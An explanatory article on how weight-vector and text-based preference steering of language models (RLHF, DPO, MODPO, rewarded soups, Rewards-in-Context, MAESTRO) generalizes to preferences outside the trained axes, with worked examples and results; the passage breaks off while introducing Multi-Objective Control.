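# How weight vectors and text instructions generalize to preferences a language model was not trained on

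## What does it mean for a preference to lie outside the training axes?

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, to predict text, mostly from the web. They then train it further so that its answers suit its readers. This second stage usually sets one balance of qualities, such as helpfulness and caution, for everybody. Preference steering is a family of methods for adjusting that balance when the model is used, so that one person can get blunt, detailed answers and another can get careful ones without a new round of training for each.

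A user can state a preference as numerical weights, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, or as a written description of what they value. Developers can train a model for only a limited set of qualities, but users want many more. How well the model follows a new preference depends a good deal on how that preference relates to the qualities it was trained on.

### From human judgements to a reward

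The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. A developer starts with a language model that can already follow questions, collects human preference data and fits a reward model to the data, then optimizes the language model against the reward model's scores.

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Its training data are comparisons: a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, links these choices to the scores:

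P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters (the numbers inside a neural network) to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a 3 from one reward model need not match a 3 from another, which is a problem when adding scores from the two models.

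In the last step the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters towards responses that score well. Formally, the developer looks for the model π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before this step, and the KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the model's responses have moved since then. The constant β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Lambert explains that the penalty is needed because the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, and a model trained to maximize a proxy without restraint ends up over-optimized.

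Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It rests on the fact that the objective has an exact solution. The best model gives each response the probability

πᵣ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(πᵣ(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the language model's own probabilities:

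−log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) )

with y⁺ for the response that people chose and y⁻ for the one they rejected. The loss falls when the chosen response gains on the rejected one, relative to where both started. Lambert stresses a point that people often miss: DPO still fits a reward, which sits implicitly in the ratio π / π₀. A model that went through DPO thus has its own set of rewarded qualities, fixed by the comparisons in its data, just as an RLHF model does.

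### An assistant with two axes

The best-known pair of qualities, helpfulness and harmlessness, comes from Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected a separate set of comparisons for each. For helpfulness, paid crowdworkers asked the model for help with text-based tasks and picked the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. The researchers deliberately left both terms undefined and mostly let the crowdworkers interpret them. The two qualities often conflict, because refusing a request is safe but unhelpful, while complying can help someone do damage.

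Suppose an assistant was trained with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Helpfulness and harmlessness are its *training axes*, the preference dimensions for which it had a reward signal in training. A student asks the assistant which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and why.

A *weight vector* w = (w₁, w₂) states how much each axis counts, here with helpfulness first. Its entries are normally non-negative and sum to one, and the set of all such vectors is the *simplex*. With two axes the simplex is a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and with three it is a triangle. The weights turn the two rewards into one:

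r(x, y) = w₁ · r₁(x, y) + w₂ · r₂(x, y)

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the scores it multiplies. Suppose that a full account of the reactions scores 3 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and that a short warning scores 1 and 2. At weights of (0.7, 0.3), the full account wins by 2.1 to 1.3. At (0.3, 0.7), the warning wins by 1.7 to 0.9, and the two tie at equal weights. If every harmlessness score is multiplied by ten, the warning also wins at (0.7, 0.3), by 6.7 to 2.1, although the user's weights have not changed. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, describe the same problem in a DPO-based steering method, where the reward that varies most determines which response counts as better unless the rewards share a scale.

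Training a separate model for every weight vector quickly takes too much compute. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) instead trains one model per reward from a shared starting point, then averages the models' parameters in the proportions the user chooses. Lee and colleagues train a single model, MAESTRO, and put the weights into the prompt as a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. Both are *weight-steered models*, because a weight vector sets their behaviour. In one published MAESTRO sample, a user asks which animals he can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. At equal weights, it also advises him to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declines to answer.

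A related method, Rewards-in-Context (RiC), puts target rewards in the prompt instead of weights. Each target is the score the response should reach on one axis. Developers need to know the range of each reward, since a target of 4 can be modest on one scale and impossible on another.

### Comparing trade-offs

Each setting of the assistant yields an average helpfulness score and an average harmlessness score, which can be plotted as a point. The *Pareto front* is the set of points at which neither score can rise unless the other falls. Rame and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true front of a real language model, because better data or a better algorithm might push it outwards. Researchers therefore compare the fronts that different methods produce under the same training procedure.

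Researchers compare fronts by their *hypervolume*, a single number for the size of the region a front covers. Each point on the front covers the rectangle between itself and a reference point that is worse than everything on the chart. The hypervolume is the total area of these rectangles, counting overlaps once. With the reference at (0, 0), a front made of the points (3, 1) and (1, 2) covers 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 units. A higher hypervolume is better, but Rame and colleagues measure the area left between the front and an ideal point, so in their results lower is better. Values from different papers are rarely comparable because they depend on the reference point and the scale of each reward. The chart has only as many dimensions as there are training axes, so a quality that no reward model scores cannot affect the hypervolume.

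### Preferences in words

The second way of steering uses the *system message*, text that comes before the user's request and tells the model how to respond. Chat models receive their input in parts labelled by role, which Lambert lists as system, user and assistant. The user typically does not see the system message. In Lambert's example, it tells the model to answer in the style of a pirate. A *text-steered model* is one whose behaviour follows from a written description of preferences, usually in the system message. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) trained one such model, Janus, on a large collection of these descriptions.

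The two ways differ in whether the preference is limited to a fixed list of dimensions, not in whether it arrives as text. MAESTRO's prompt is ordinary English, but only a weight vector in it varies from user to user, so the prompt conveys no more about a user's preference than the vector does. With two axes, that is a single free number, because the weights sum to one. A written description has no such limit, so the chemistry student can write that she is sixteen, has an exam on Friday and dislikes bullet points, even if no developer foresaw any of these details. Whether the model will act on them is a separate question that requires experiments.

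### Five kinds of novelty

The student, or someone else in her house, might ask the assistant for something it was never trained to give. The request can be new in at least five ways.

The mildest case is a *new weighting inside the simplex*. Training covered helpfulness weights of 0.6 and 0.7, and the student sets the weight to 0.65. Her trade-off lies between two that the model was trained on, so serving her takes *interpolation*, meaning that the behaviour should change smoothly between the trained settings.

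She might instead ask for *a weighting or a target reward beyond the trained range*, such as "be more forthcoming than your most forthcoming setting". As a weighting, this could be (1.3, −0.3), a vector outside the simplex that counts harmlessness against a response. In a system that takes target rewards, it could be a helpfulness score of 6 when the best answer in training reached 4. This is *extrapolation*, and it can also happen within the simplex. If training stopped at weights of 0.8, then (1, 0) is already beyond the range. The formula for the weighted reward still returns a number for any of these requests, but no training example shows the model how to answer for that number.

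Another case is *composition*, a new combination of known preferences. Suppose some system messages in training asked for full technical explanations and others asked for answers safe for a child to read, but none asked for both. The student's father then writes, "Explain the reactions in full, for my ten-year-old." The model has seen each kind of request separately but must now satisfy both in one answer. Composition can overlap with interpolation. When a developer trains one model for each reward and then averages their parameters, an even mixture is both a point between two trained settings and the first combination of the two preferences.

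The fourth kind is *a new preference that some weighting of the axes reproduces*. Suppose a user writes, "Give me the facts, but always tell me what the rules are and what could go wrong." No reward model is called "facts with caveats", but the answer about hunting that MAESTRO gave at equal weights looked much like that, so the user might be content with the dial at the midpoint. In the terms of Rame and colleagues, the user has her own reward, which the developers never saw but which is a weighted sum of the rewards they trained on. With a new weighting, the user supplies the weight vector herself, for example by setting the dial to 0.65, but here somebody has to find it. Rame and colleagues propose trying many mixtures on sample prompts and keeping the one that does best by the user's own reward.

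The last kind is the *off-axis preference*, which no weighting of the training axes expresses. The student wants the assistant to teach her by asking questions and to hold back the answers until she has worked them out. Suppose a reply built from leading questions scores 1 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, so that its weighted total is 1 at every setting of the dial. The short warning from earlier, with scores of 1 and 2, scores higher at every setting except full weight on helpfulness, where the full account scores 3 and the questions score 1. The reply the student asked for therefore never ranks first.

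Whether a wish is off-axis depends on what the reward models learned to score, which the axis names don't reliably indicate. If the crowdworkers of Bai and colleagues had often judged a good leading question to be the more helpful reply, the helpfulness score would have rewarded such questions, and the student's wish would belong to the fourth kind. In an example Lee and colleagues give from MAESTRO, the humour axis is a classifier that tells humorous text from other text. In practice it rewards brief, casual replies over long expository ones, so a user who only wants short answers might get them by increasing the weight on humour.

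"Off-axis" describes how a preference relates to the rewards used in training, not whether the model is able to satisfy it. For example, a model that has read much of the web has presumably read many dialogues in which a teacher guides a pupil by asking questions, and it may be able to write a good one on request. But if the assistant is steered by weights, the student may have no weight to set that would produce such a dialogue.

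### Unseen by what standard?

Researchers use "unseen preferences" and similar phrases for several of these kinds. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) mean weight vectors on the simplex that they left out of the training set, which is the first kind. The Janus team mean system messages, and the values expressed in them, that were absent from the training data. Such a message might be of the third, fourth or fifth kind, or might only reword a request that was in the training data. Rame and colleagues speak of generalizing across the entire space of preferences, by which they mean the space spanned by their chosen rewards.

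Lee and colleagues report two further tests of MAESTRO that they classify as generalization. In the first, they prompt a model trained on one pair of objectives for another pair. In the second, they rescore the model's existing answers with reward models not used in training. The second test is a useful check on whether a method has merely learned the quirks of one scorer, but it involves no new user request.

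All of these are legitimate uses of the word "unseen", and a reader who sees it in an abstract cannot tell which one applies. To find out, the reader has to check which weightings or messages the training included, what the test asked for, and what scored the answers. The first two are usually easy to look up for weight vectors. They are harder to determine for text, because nobody can list everything that 100,000 system messages have in common, and a new message has no label showing whether some mixture of preferences from training would have served it equally well.

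The distinction matters because success with one kind of preference is weak evidence of success with another. An assistant can respond correctly to every helpfulness setting from 0.6 to 0.7 and still give the chemistry student no way to ask for questions.

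## Which preferences can a weight vector express at all?

More training on the same two axes would not solve the chemistry student's problem. Most weight-steered models are built to optimize the same objective, which has an exact solution, so we can work out what an ideal model would do at each weight vector and which preferences it would still fail to satisfy.

### One objective, one solution

With N training axes, the reward models give each response N scores, r₁(x, y) to r_N(x, y). Write w · r(x, y) for their weighted sum, w₁r₁ + … + w_N r_N. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, put this sum where ordinary RLHF has a single reward. The developer then looks for the model π that maximizes

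average of w · r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

where β and the reference model π₀ are the same as in ordinary RLHF. As with a single reward, the best model is

π_w(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(w · r(x, y) / β) / Z_w(x)

so a response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times the exponential of its weighted reward over β. To see why, take logarithms of this formula, solve for w · r and substitute the result into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes

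β log Z_w(x) − β · KL(π, π_w)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π_w, so π_w is the only maximizer.

Z_w cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt:

π_w(y₁ | x) / π_w(y₂ | x) = π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) · exp(w · (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β)

At β = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 in weighted reward multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a lead of 0.5 multiplies them by about 148. If two responses have the same score on every axis, the exponential equals 1 for any w, so the odds are the same as under the reference model.

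### Four replies to the student

Suppose the assistant has only four possible replies to the question about cleaning products, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.25. Put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The full account of the reactions scores (1, 0) and the bare warning (0, 1). A reply made of leading questions scores (0.4, 0.4), and so does a rambling half-answer. The student wants the questions and nothing else. With β = 0.1, the formula gives these probabilities:

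| Weights | Full account | Warning | Questions | Half-answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0.995 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.895 | 0.016 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| (−2, −2) | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.491 | 0.491 |

On the simplex, the questions are most probable at equal weights, at about 0.134, which is little more than half their probability before steering. Their weighted total is 0.4 at every setting, while the better of the first two replies always totals at least 0.5. The questions' probability on the simplex stays below 0.25 whatever the value of β.

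Weights of (−1, −1) raise the probability of the questions to about 0.440. These weights favor less helpfulness and less harmlessness, so they work only because the questions have a lower total score than the two extremes. If the assistant could also give a vague non-answer that scores 0 on both axes, with the same reference probability as the other replies, that non-answer would have a probability of about 99.9% at (−1, −1).

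No weights can raise the probability of the questions above 0.5. The half-answer has the same two scores and the same reference probability as the questions, so it is always equally likely.

A sentence such as "teach me by asking questions" could describe the difference between the two replies. In the formula, the weights act only through the exponential, but a sentence in the prompt can also change the reference probabilities. Lee and colleagues write the solution for MAESTRO this way, with a reference model that receives the same prefix as the trained one. Suppose the sentence changed the reference probability of the reply that asks questions to 0.7 and that of each other reply to 0.1. At equal weights, the reply that asks questions would then have a probability of about 0.52, which no weight vector could achieve alone. This works only if the reference model already responds to the sentence.

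### How many preferences that leaves

The N weights, one per axis, sum to one, so only N − 1 of them are free. Dropping that constraint adds one more free number, the overall scale of the weights. The solution depends on the weights only through w / β, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β. By comparison, specifying an arbitrary set of probabilities for four replies takes three numbers. Real prompts have vastly more possible replies, so varying the weights can produce only a very small fraction of all possible models.

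N − 1 is also only an upper limit, because changing a free weight may barely affect the model's output. On a summarization task, Lee and colleagues paired a general preference reward with a reward for faithfulness to the source text. MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries across the whole range of weights, and even training a separate model for each weight vector gave only slightly different results. When two rewards barely conflict, one model can do well on both, so changing the weights has little effect. These two reward models ordered pairs of responses the same way 43.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. For harmlessness and helpfulness on dialogue, the figure was about 26%, so raising one usually lowered the other.

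The formula also gives an exact test for whether a weight vector can express a preference. Suppose the user has a reward of her own, u(x, y). Adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt changes nothing, because it cancels in Z. A weight vector therefore produces the ideal model for this user exactly when

u(x, y) = w · r(x, y) + c(x)

for some c, with the same w on every prompt. The student's reward, 1 for the questions and 0 for everything else, fails the test because the right-hand side is always the same for the questions and the half-answer.

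Requiring the same w on every prompt also rules out some ordinary preferences. For example, a user may want a cautious assistant for medical questions and a blunt one for programming. Each of these can be expressed as a weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness, but no single weight vector covers both, so the user would have to change w between questions.

### What Lemma 1 guarantees

Rame and colleagues prove that, for a user who passes the test, averaging the parameters of specialist models, each trained on one reward, can give the best model available. They assume that for every undominated combination of average scores that training could reach, some average of the specialists' parameters reaches the same scores (their Hypothesis 2).

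Let R₁ to R_N be a model's average scores on the training axes, and suppose the user's own reward is

R̂ = μ₁R₁ + … + μ_N R_N

with μ on the simplex. Lemma 1 states that if Hypothesis 2 holds, there are proportions λ, also on the simplex, at which the averaged model is optimal for R̂.

The proof starts with the model that maximizes R̂ among all those the training procedure could reach. No other reachable model can score higher on every axis, because it would then have a higher weighted sum too. The maximizer's scores are thus on the Pareto front, and by Hypothesis 2 some averaged model has the same scores. That averaged model therefore has the same R̂ and is also optimal.

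Under the lemma, the mixing proportions λ need not equal the user's weights μ. Rame and colleagues work out a simplified case in which each reward falls off quadratically as the parameters move away from that reward's own best model. In this case, λ is found by multiplying each of the user's weights by the steepness of the corresponding reward, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. If the first reward falls off four times as steeply as the second, a user with weights of (0.5, 0.5) needs a mixture of (0.8, 0.2). In practice, a developer can set λ to the user's weights or try several values on sample prompts.

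Lemma 1 is a weaker guarantee than it may look because Hypothesis 2 comes close to assuming its conclusion. Rame and colleagues call Hypothesis 2 a working hypothesis and support it mainly with experiments, along with approximate proofs for quadratic rewards. The lemma also requires non-negative weights. If a user counts harmlessness against a response, her reward is still linear in the training rewards, but her best model may not lie on the Pareto front, in which case the first step of the proof fails.

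The larger restriction is that a weight vector can express only linear preferences. Suppose a user wants the most helpful reply among those that meet a fixed standard of safety. The harmlessness score matters a great deal to her below that standard and not at all above it, which no constant weight can represent. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only linear rewards and that linear rewards cannot capture every human preference, although in their captioning tests averaging also helped on some metrics outside the theory.

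### How far a new preference lies from the trained ones

Lemma 1 does not cover a user whose reward is only approximately a weighted sum. For this case, older work on reinforcement learning agents gives a bound that grows with the distance between the new task and the trained ones.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose goal changes while their environment stays the same. The reward at each step is φ · w, where φ lists features of what just happened and w weights each feature by how desirable it is. They give the example of an animal that values food and water differently depending on whether it is hungry or thirsty.

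A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For each policy it has learned, the agent estimates the *successor features* ψ, the total of each feature it expects to collect from now on by following that policy, with each further step discounted by another factor of γ. The policy's value under any weights w is ψ · w, so the agent can revalue all its old policies for new weights by simple multiplication. At every step it takes the action with the highest value under any of these policies, a rule called generalized policy improvement. If the value estimates are exact, the agent does at least as well on the new task as the best of the old policies would.

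Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extended the theory to rewards that no weighting of the features expresses. Their bound is

loss on the new task ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) · ( ‖r − rᵢ‖ + minⱼ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖ + ε )

Here r is the new reward, rᵢ is the nearest reward that some weighting of the features can express, and the rⱼ are the rewards the agent trained on. The double bars stand for the largest gap between two rewards in any situation, and ε is the error in the value estimates. If the features can express the new reward, ‖r − rᵢ‖ is zero and the bound reduces to the theorem of the 2016 paper. The gap between rᵢ and a trained reward is then at most the distance between their weight vectors times the greatest length of φ, so training on a nearby weight vector tightens the guarantee.

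Training on more weight vectors can shrink minⱼ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖, but it does not change ‖r − rᵢ‖, which depends only on the features. In the student's case, if a whole reply counts as one step, then γ = 0 and the factor in front is 2. Any weighting gives the questions and the half-answer the same score, while she gives them 1 and 0, so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 about one of them. The bound on her loss is therefore at least 1. Her loss can't exceed 1 anyway, because her reward runs from 0 to 1, so the theorem gives her no useful guarantee.

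The theorem is analogous to the language model case, but its numbers do not carry over directly because it concerns agents that choose among old policies at each step, with no penalty for drifting from a reference model. It is also a worst-case bound, so an agent may do much better than it guarantees.

The 2018 paper shows that an agent can use the trained rewards themselves as the features, which makes the link to reward models closer. A developer then has to ask whether every reward that users will want is close to some linear combination of the trained rewards. The 2016 paper points out that any reward can in principle be expressed by adding it to the list of features. For an assistant, that would mean training another reward model for each preference missing from the list.

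### One training run for each weighting

Even when a weight vector can express a preference, a developer still has to produce a model for it. In the standard approach, multi-objective RLHF, the developer fixes one weight vector, runs reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of rewards, and starts again for the next vector. Zhou and colleagues replaced the reinforcement learning with multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), an extension of DPO.

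Like DPO, MODPO begins with the exact solution, solved for the reward:

w · r(x, y) = β log(π_w(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z_w(x)

The developer picks one axis, k, for which there are comparisons between responses, and trains reward models for the others. Write w₋ₖ and r₋ₖ for the weights and rewards of all axes except k. Moving those to the other side and dividing by wₖ gives an expression for rₖ alone. When it goes into the Bradley-Terry formula for the comparisons on axis k, Z_w cancels, and the loss is

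−log σ( (β / wₖ) · [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))] − m )

with the margin

m = (1 / wₖ) · w₋ₖ · [r₋ₖ(x, y⁺) − r₋ₖ(x, y⁻)]

With wₖ = 1 and no margin, this is ordinary DPO. The margin corrects for how much better or worse the chosen response is on the other axes.

In the first version of the student's example, the full account scored 3 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and the warning scored 1 and 2. If the comparisons are about helpfulness, the full account is the chosen response, with a true lead of 2. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the average loss is lowest when the whole expression inside σ equals 2.

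At weights of (0.7, 0.3), the margin is (0.3 / 0.7) × (0 − 2), or about −0.86. The expression equals 2 when the log ratio π / π₀ of the full account exceeds that of the warning by 0.8 / β. At (0.3, 0.7), the margin is about −4.67 and the required difference is −0.8 / β, so the warning must have the higher log ratio. Changing the weights therefore reverses the direction of training on the same comparison with the same label.

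MODPO treats the weights as constants in the loss, so each training run produces a model for one set of weights, and a user can't give the finished model different ones. If a developer has trained models at helpfulness weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and a user wants 0.7, the developer has to train another language model, though they can reuse the reward models for the other axes.

Each training run took fairly little compute in 2023. Zhou and colleagues report 4.0 GPU hours per model with MODPO and 13.8 with multi-objective RLHF for a task balancing helpfulness and harmlessness, and 9.4 and 34.0 for answering questions about a given text. On simulated preferences, MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF, with better helpfulness and slightly worse harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues list their use of only automatic scoring as a limitation.

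The number of training runs is a bigger problem. Zhou and colleagues covered the line between helpfulness and harmlessness with six weight vectors, in steps of 0.2. The same spacing takes 21 vectors with three axes and 126 with five. Newer methods avoid separate runs by training a single model to take the weight vector as input. Lee and colleagues report in 2026 that MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours for all weightings together, about a tenth of the time separate training took in their set-up. But MAESTRO still trains on the same kind of weighted sum, so the weights mean the same thing as before. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that preferences combine linearly may not always hold.

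### Do weighted sums cover their own axes?

Weight vectors have trouble with preferences that the axes do not measure, and they may also be unable to express some trade-offs between the axes themselves. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue that fixed weighted sums provably miss the non-convex parts of a Pareto front, where it curves inwards.

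On a chart with one axis for each reward, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximizing the total means pushing the line outwards until it touches the last attainable point. That point can be at a corner or on a bulge, but it cannot be at the bottom of a dent, because a point on at least one side of the dent is farther out. The student's questions, at (0.4, 0.4), are in such a dent. No other reply beats them on both axes, but they lie inside the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so no weighting on the simplex ranks them first.

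One reply is that the dent disappears if a model can mix its behaviour. A model that gives the full account half the time and the warning half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both axes. Lee and colleagues, using a lemma from earlier work on a method called Panacea, note that if mixing is always possible, the set of attainable averages is convex and weighted sums with positive weights can reach the whole front. They add that this is an idealization for any single model, because a network with a fixed number of parameters may be unable to represent every mixture. MAESTRO's fronts match those of separately trained models, but those models also maximized weighted sums, so the comparison cannot reveal points that both approaches miss.

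The mixing argument holds for averages, but a user reads one reply at a time. Suppose a user judges each reply by the lower of its two scores. She gives the questions 0.4 and both extremes 0, so a coin toss between the extremes always gets 0 from her, even though its average scores are better on the chart. The dent does not matter for a user whose reward really is a weighted sum with non-negative weights, because her best point maximizes that sum and a weight vector can find it. How serious the objection is depends on how many users have non-linear preferences of this sort, which a Pareto front cannot show.

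Lu and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the rewards or their weights during training. One of their methods keeps the user's weights but multiplies the weighted reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2 that rises when a training step has enlarged the hypervolume. They tested it on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, using three reinforcement learning algorithms and three weight vectors. The average scores along the front improved on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons, but at least one score got worse in the other five.

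These results are weak evidence about dents. The factor never changes the ratio between the axes, so it doesn't change the ranking of responses at any step, and the gains may come from more effective training. Their other method does change the ratio. It uses the gradients to estimate which objective would contribute most to overall improvement, and it produced better fronts than fixed weights on the same problems. But it is meant for cases where no user preference is available, so the training process chooses the weights rather than a user.

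Even a method that reached every dent could not distinguish the questions from the half-answer in the student's case, because both have the same two scores. Any rule that combines only those scores, linear or not, ranks them equally. Telling them apart requires a third reward model or a description in words.

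## What happens between the trained weightings, and beyond them?

The exact solution π_w changes smoothly with w, so the ideal model for a helpfulness weight of 0.65 behaves much like those for 0.6 and 0.7. An ideal model also exists for weights outside the simplex, such as (1.3, −0.3). Experiments are needed to show how close a real network gets to either ideal. Researchers have tested interpolation repeatedly since 2023, mostly with good results. There is much less evidence on extrapolation, and part of the case against it is based on arithmetic rather than experiments.

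### Averaging the specialists

For a rewarded soup, Rame and colleagues train each specialist with reinforcement learning, always starting from the same instruction-following model. If the N specialists have parameters θ₁ to θ_N, every other model in the soup is an average of these:

θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N

The average is an ordinary network of the same size, so it costs no more to run than one specialist.

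It is not obvious that this should work. A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the midpoint between two good sets of parameters could be a network that writes gibberish. Rame and colleagues therefore state a working hypothesis, which they call linear mode connectivity. For every reward k,

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_N R_k(θ_N)

If the helpfulness specialist averages 3 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and the harmlessness specialist averages 1 and 2 respectively, an even mixture must score at least 2 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness. On a chart, the front must lie on or above the straight line between the specialists.

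The hypothesis depends on the shared starting point, and Rame and colleagues note that it fails for networks trained from scratch. Fine-tuning moves the parameters only a short distance, over which rewards may fall roughly quadratically, as in the simplified case described earlier. For example, if moving from the helpfulness specialist to the harmlessness specialist lowers helpfulness by 4 points and the loss is quadratic, then the loss halfway there is a quarter as large, or 1 point, which is less than the 2 points the hypothesis would allow.

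In their main language experiments in 2023, Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to summarize text, using one reward model for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They compared the soup, which took two training runs, with models trained separately at a series of weightings. They measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, so lower is better. The soup came close to the separate models on both kinds of text. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for the soup and 0.340 for the separate models, a difference of about 8%. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for the soup and 1.186 for the separate models.

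These were fairly easy cases for averaging, though. Completeness and accuracy don't conflict much. In the other language tasks, which included answering technical questions and acting as an assistant, the reward models all scored whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training, so the two specialists being averaged had learned roughly the same thing.

He and colleagues later ran the comparison on objectives that conflict more, using Llama-2-7B as the base model and measuring hypervolume, where higher is better. For harmlessness and helpfulness, separately trained models reached 9.047 and the soup 8.905. For humour and helpfulness, the figures were 6.769 and 6.100. The soup had an advantage because it contributed eleven points to its front and the separate models only five. Merging therefore seems to reduce hypervolume when the objectives conflict, by about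 2% to 10% in these tests.

### Scores in the prompt

A soup still needs one reinforcement learning run per reward. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains a single model and replaces reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given responses. In this method, RiC, the reward models score every response in an existing set of prompts and responses. The developer rescales each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, rounds the scores to one decimal place and adds them to the prompt. If the full account of the cleaning products scores 1.3 on helpfulness and −0.7 on harmlessness, the model is given the student's question followed by those two numbers, and learns to produce the account.

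Bad responses are useful here too, because the model learns from them what low-scoring responses look like. The user later requests high scores to get a good response.

Responses that score high on several rewards at once are rare. In the dialogue data that Yang and colleagues used, most responses cluster around the middle and few are near the Pareto front. To fill the gap, they added an online stage in which the model receives prompts with the maximum target on every reward except one, and a random target on that one. The reward models then score its responses. Yang and colleagues discard a response only if it falls below a threshold, such as the 70th percentile, on every reward, so they keep a response that does very well on a single reward. They then fine-tune the model on the remaining responses and similarly filtered original data.

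A user who thinks in weights needs a rule that turns them into target scores. The obvious rule maps each weight linearly onto the range of its reward, but Yang and colleagues found that it typically misses the front. They instead choose the targets that maximize the weighted sum, subject to an assumed limit on how high all the scores can be together. With two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is a quarter-circle for a parameter p of 2 and a square for p = ∞. A square would give every user the maximum on both rewards, so for p = ∞ they use an adjusted rule. If N is the number of rewards,

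target = maximum, if the weight is at least 1/N

target = minimum + N · weight · (maximum − minimum), otherwise

With weights of (0.7, 0.3) and rewards that run from −2 to 2, the first target is 2.0 because the first weight is above one half. The second target is −2 + 2 × 0.3 × 4, or 0.4.

| Weights | Linear rule | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 2.0, −2.0 | 2.0, −2.0 | 2.0, −2.0 |
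| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.8, −0.8 | 1.7, −0.4 | 2.0, 0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.8, 0.8 | 2.0, 2.0 |

Under the linear rule, equal weights amount to a request for a mediocre response, which explains why the rule does badly there. Yang and colleagues found that the choice of p made little difference and used p = ∞ for simplicity. In both cases, the shape of the limit is assumed rather than measured from what the model can achieve.

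By specifying target scores, a user can in principle get replies that no choice of weights would produce. In the example of the four replies to the student, scored from 0 to 1, a user could request (0.4, 0.4) and get either the leading questions or the half-answer, neither of which ranks first at any weighting on the simplex. The p = ∞ rule prevents this request because it always requests the maximum score on the axis with the largest weight.

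Yang and colleagues report that RiC produced better fronts than both rewarded soups and separately trained models, with about 10% of the GPU hours of separate training. In 2026, Lee and colleagues measured 20.12 GPU hours for RiC and 101.94 for eleven separately trained models, a reduction of about 80% rather than 90%. The size of the reduction depends on how many weightings the developer wants to cover. A soup of two specialists took slightly less time than RiC, at 18.53 GPU hours.

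Neither RiC nor the soup is clearly better at producing the trade-offs between its trained extremes, because comparisons of their fronts differ depending on who ran them. In tests by He and colleagues, RiC beat the soup on both pairs of objectives, and beat the separately trained models on harmlessness and helpfulness by 9.257 to 9.047. Lee and colleagues used a different prompt set, BeaverTails, and found the soup well ahead of RiC on the same pair, by 8.790 to 6.603. RiC was ahead again on summaries of Reddit posts.

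### Weights as a target

Multi-Objective Control (MOC), the method of He and colleagues, combines features of the earlier ones. It trains one model with reinforcement learning and puts the weight vector itself into the prompt. Its objective has two parts. For a weight vector w, the model should maximize

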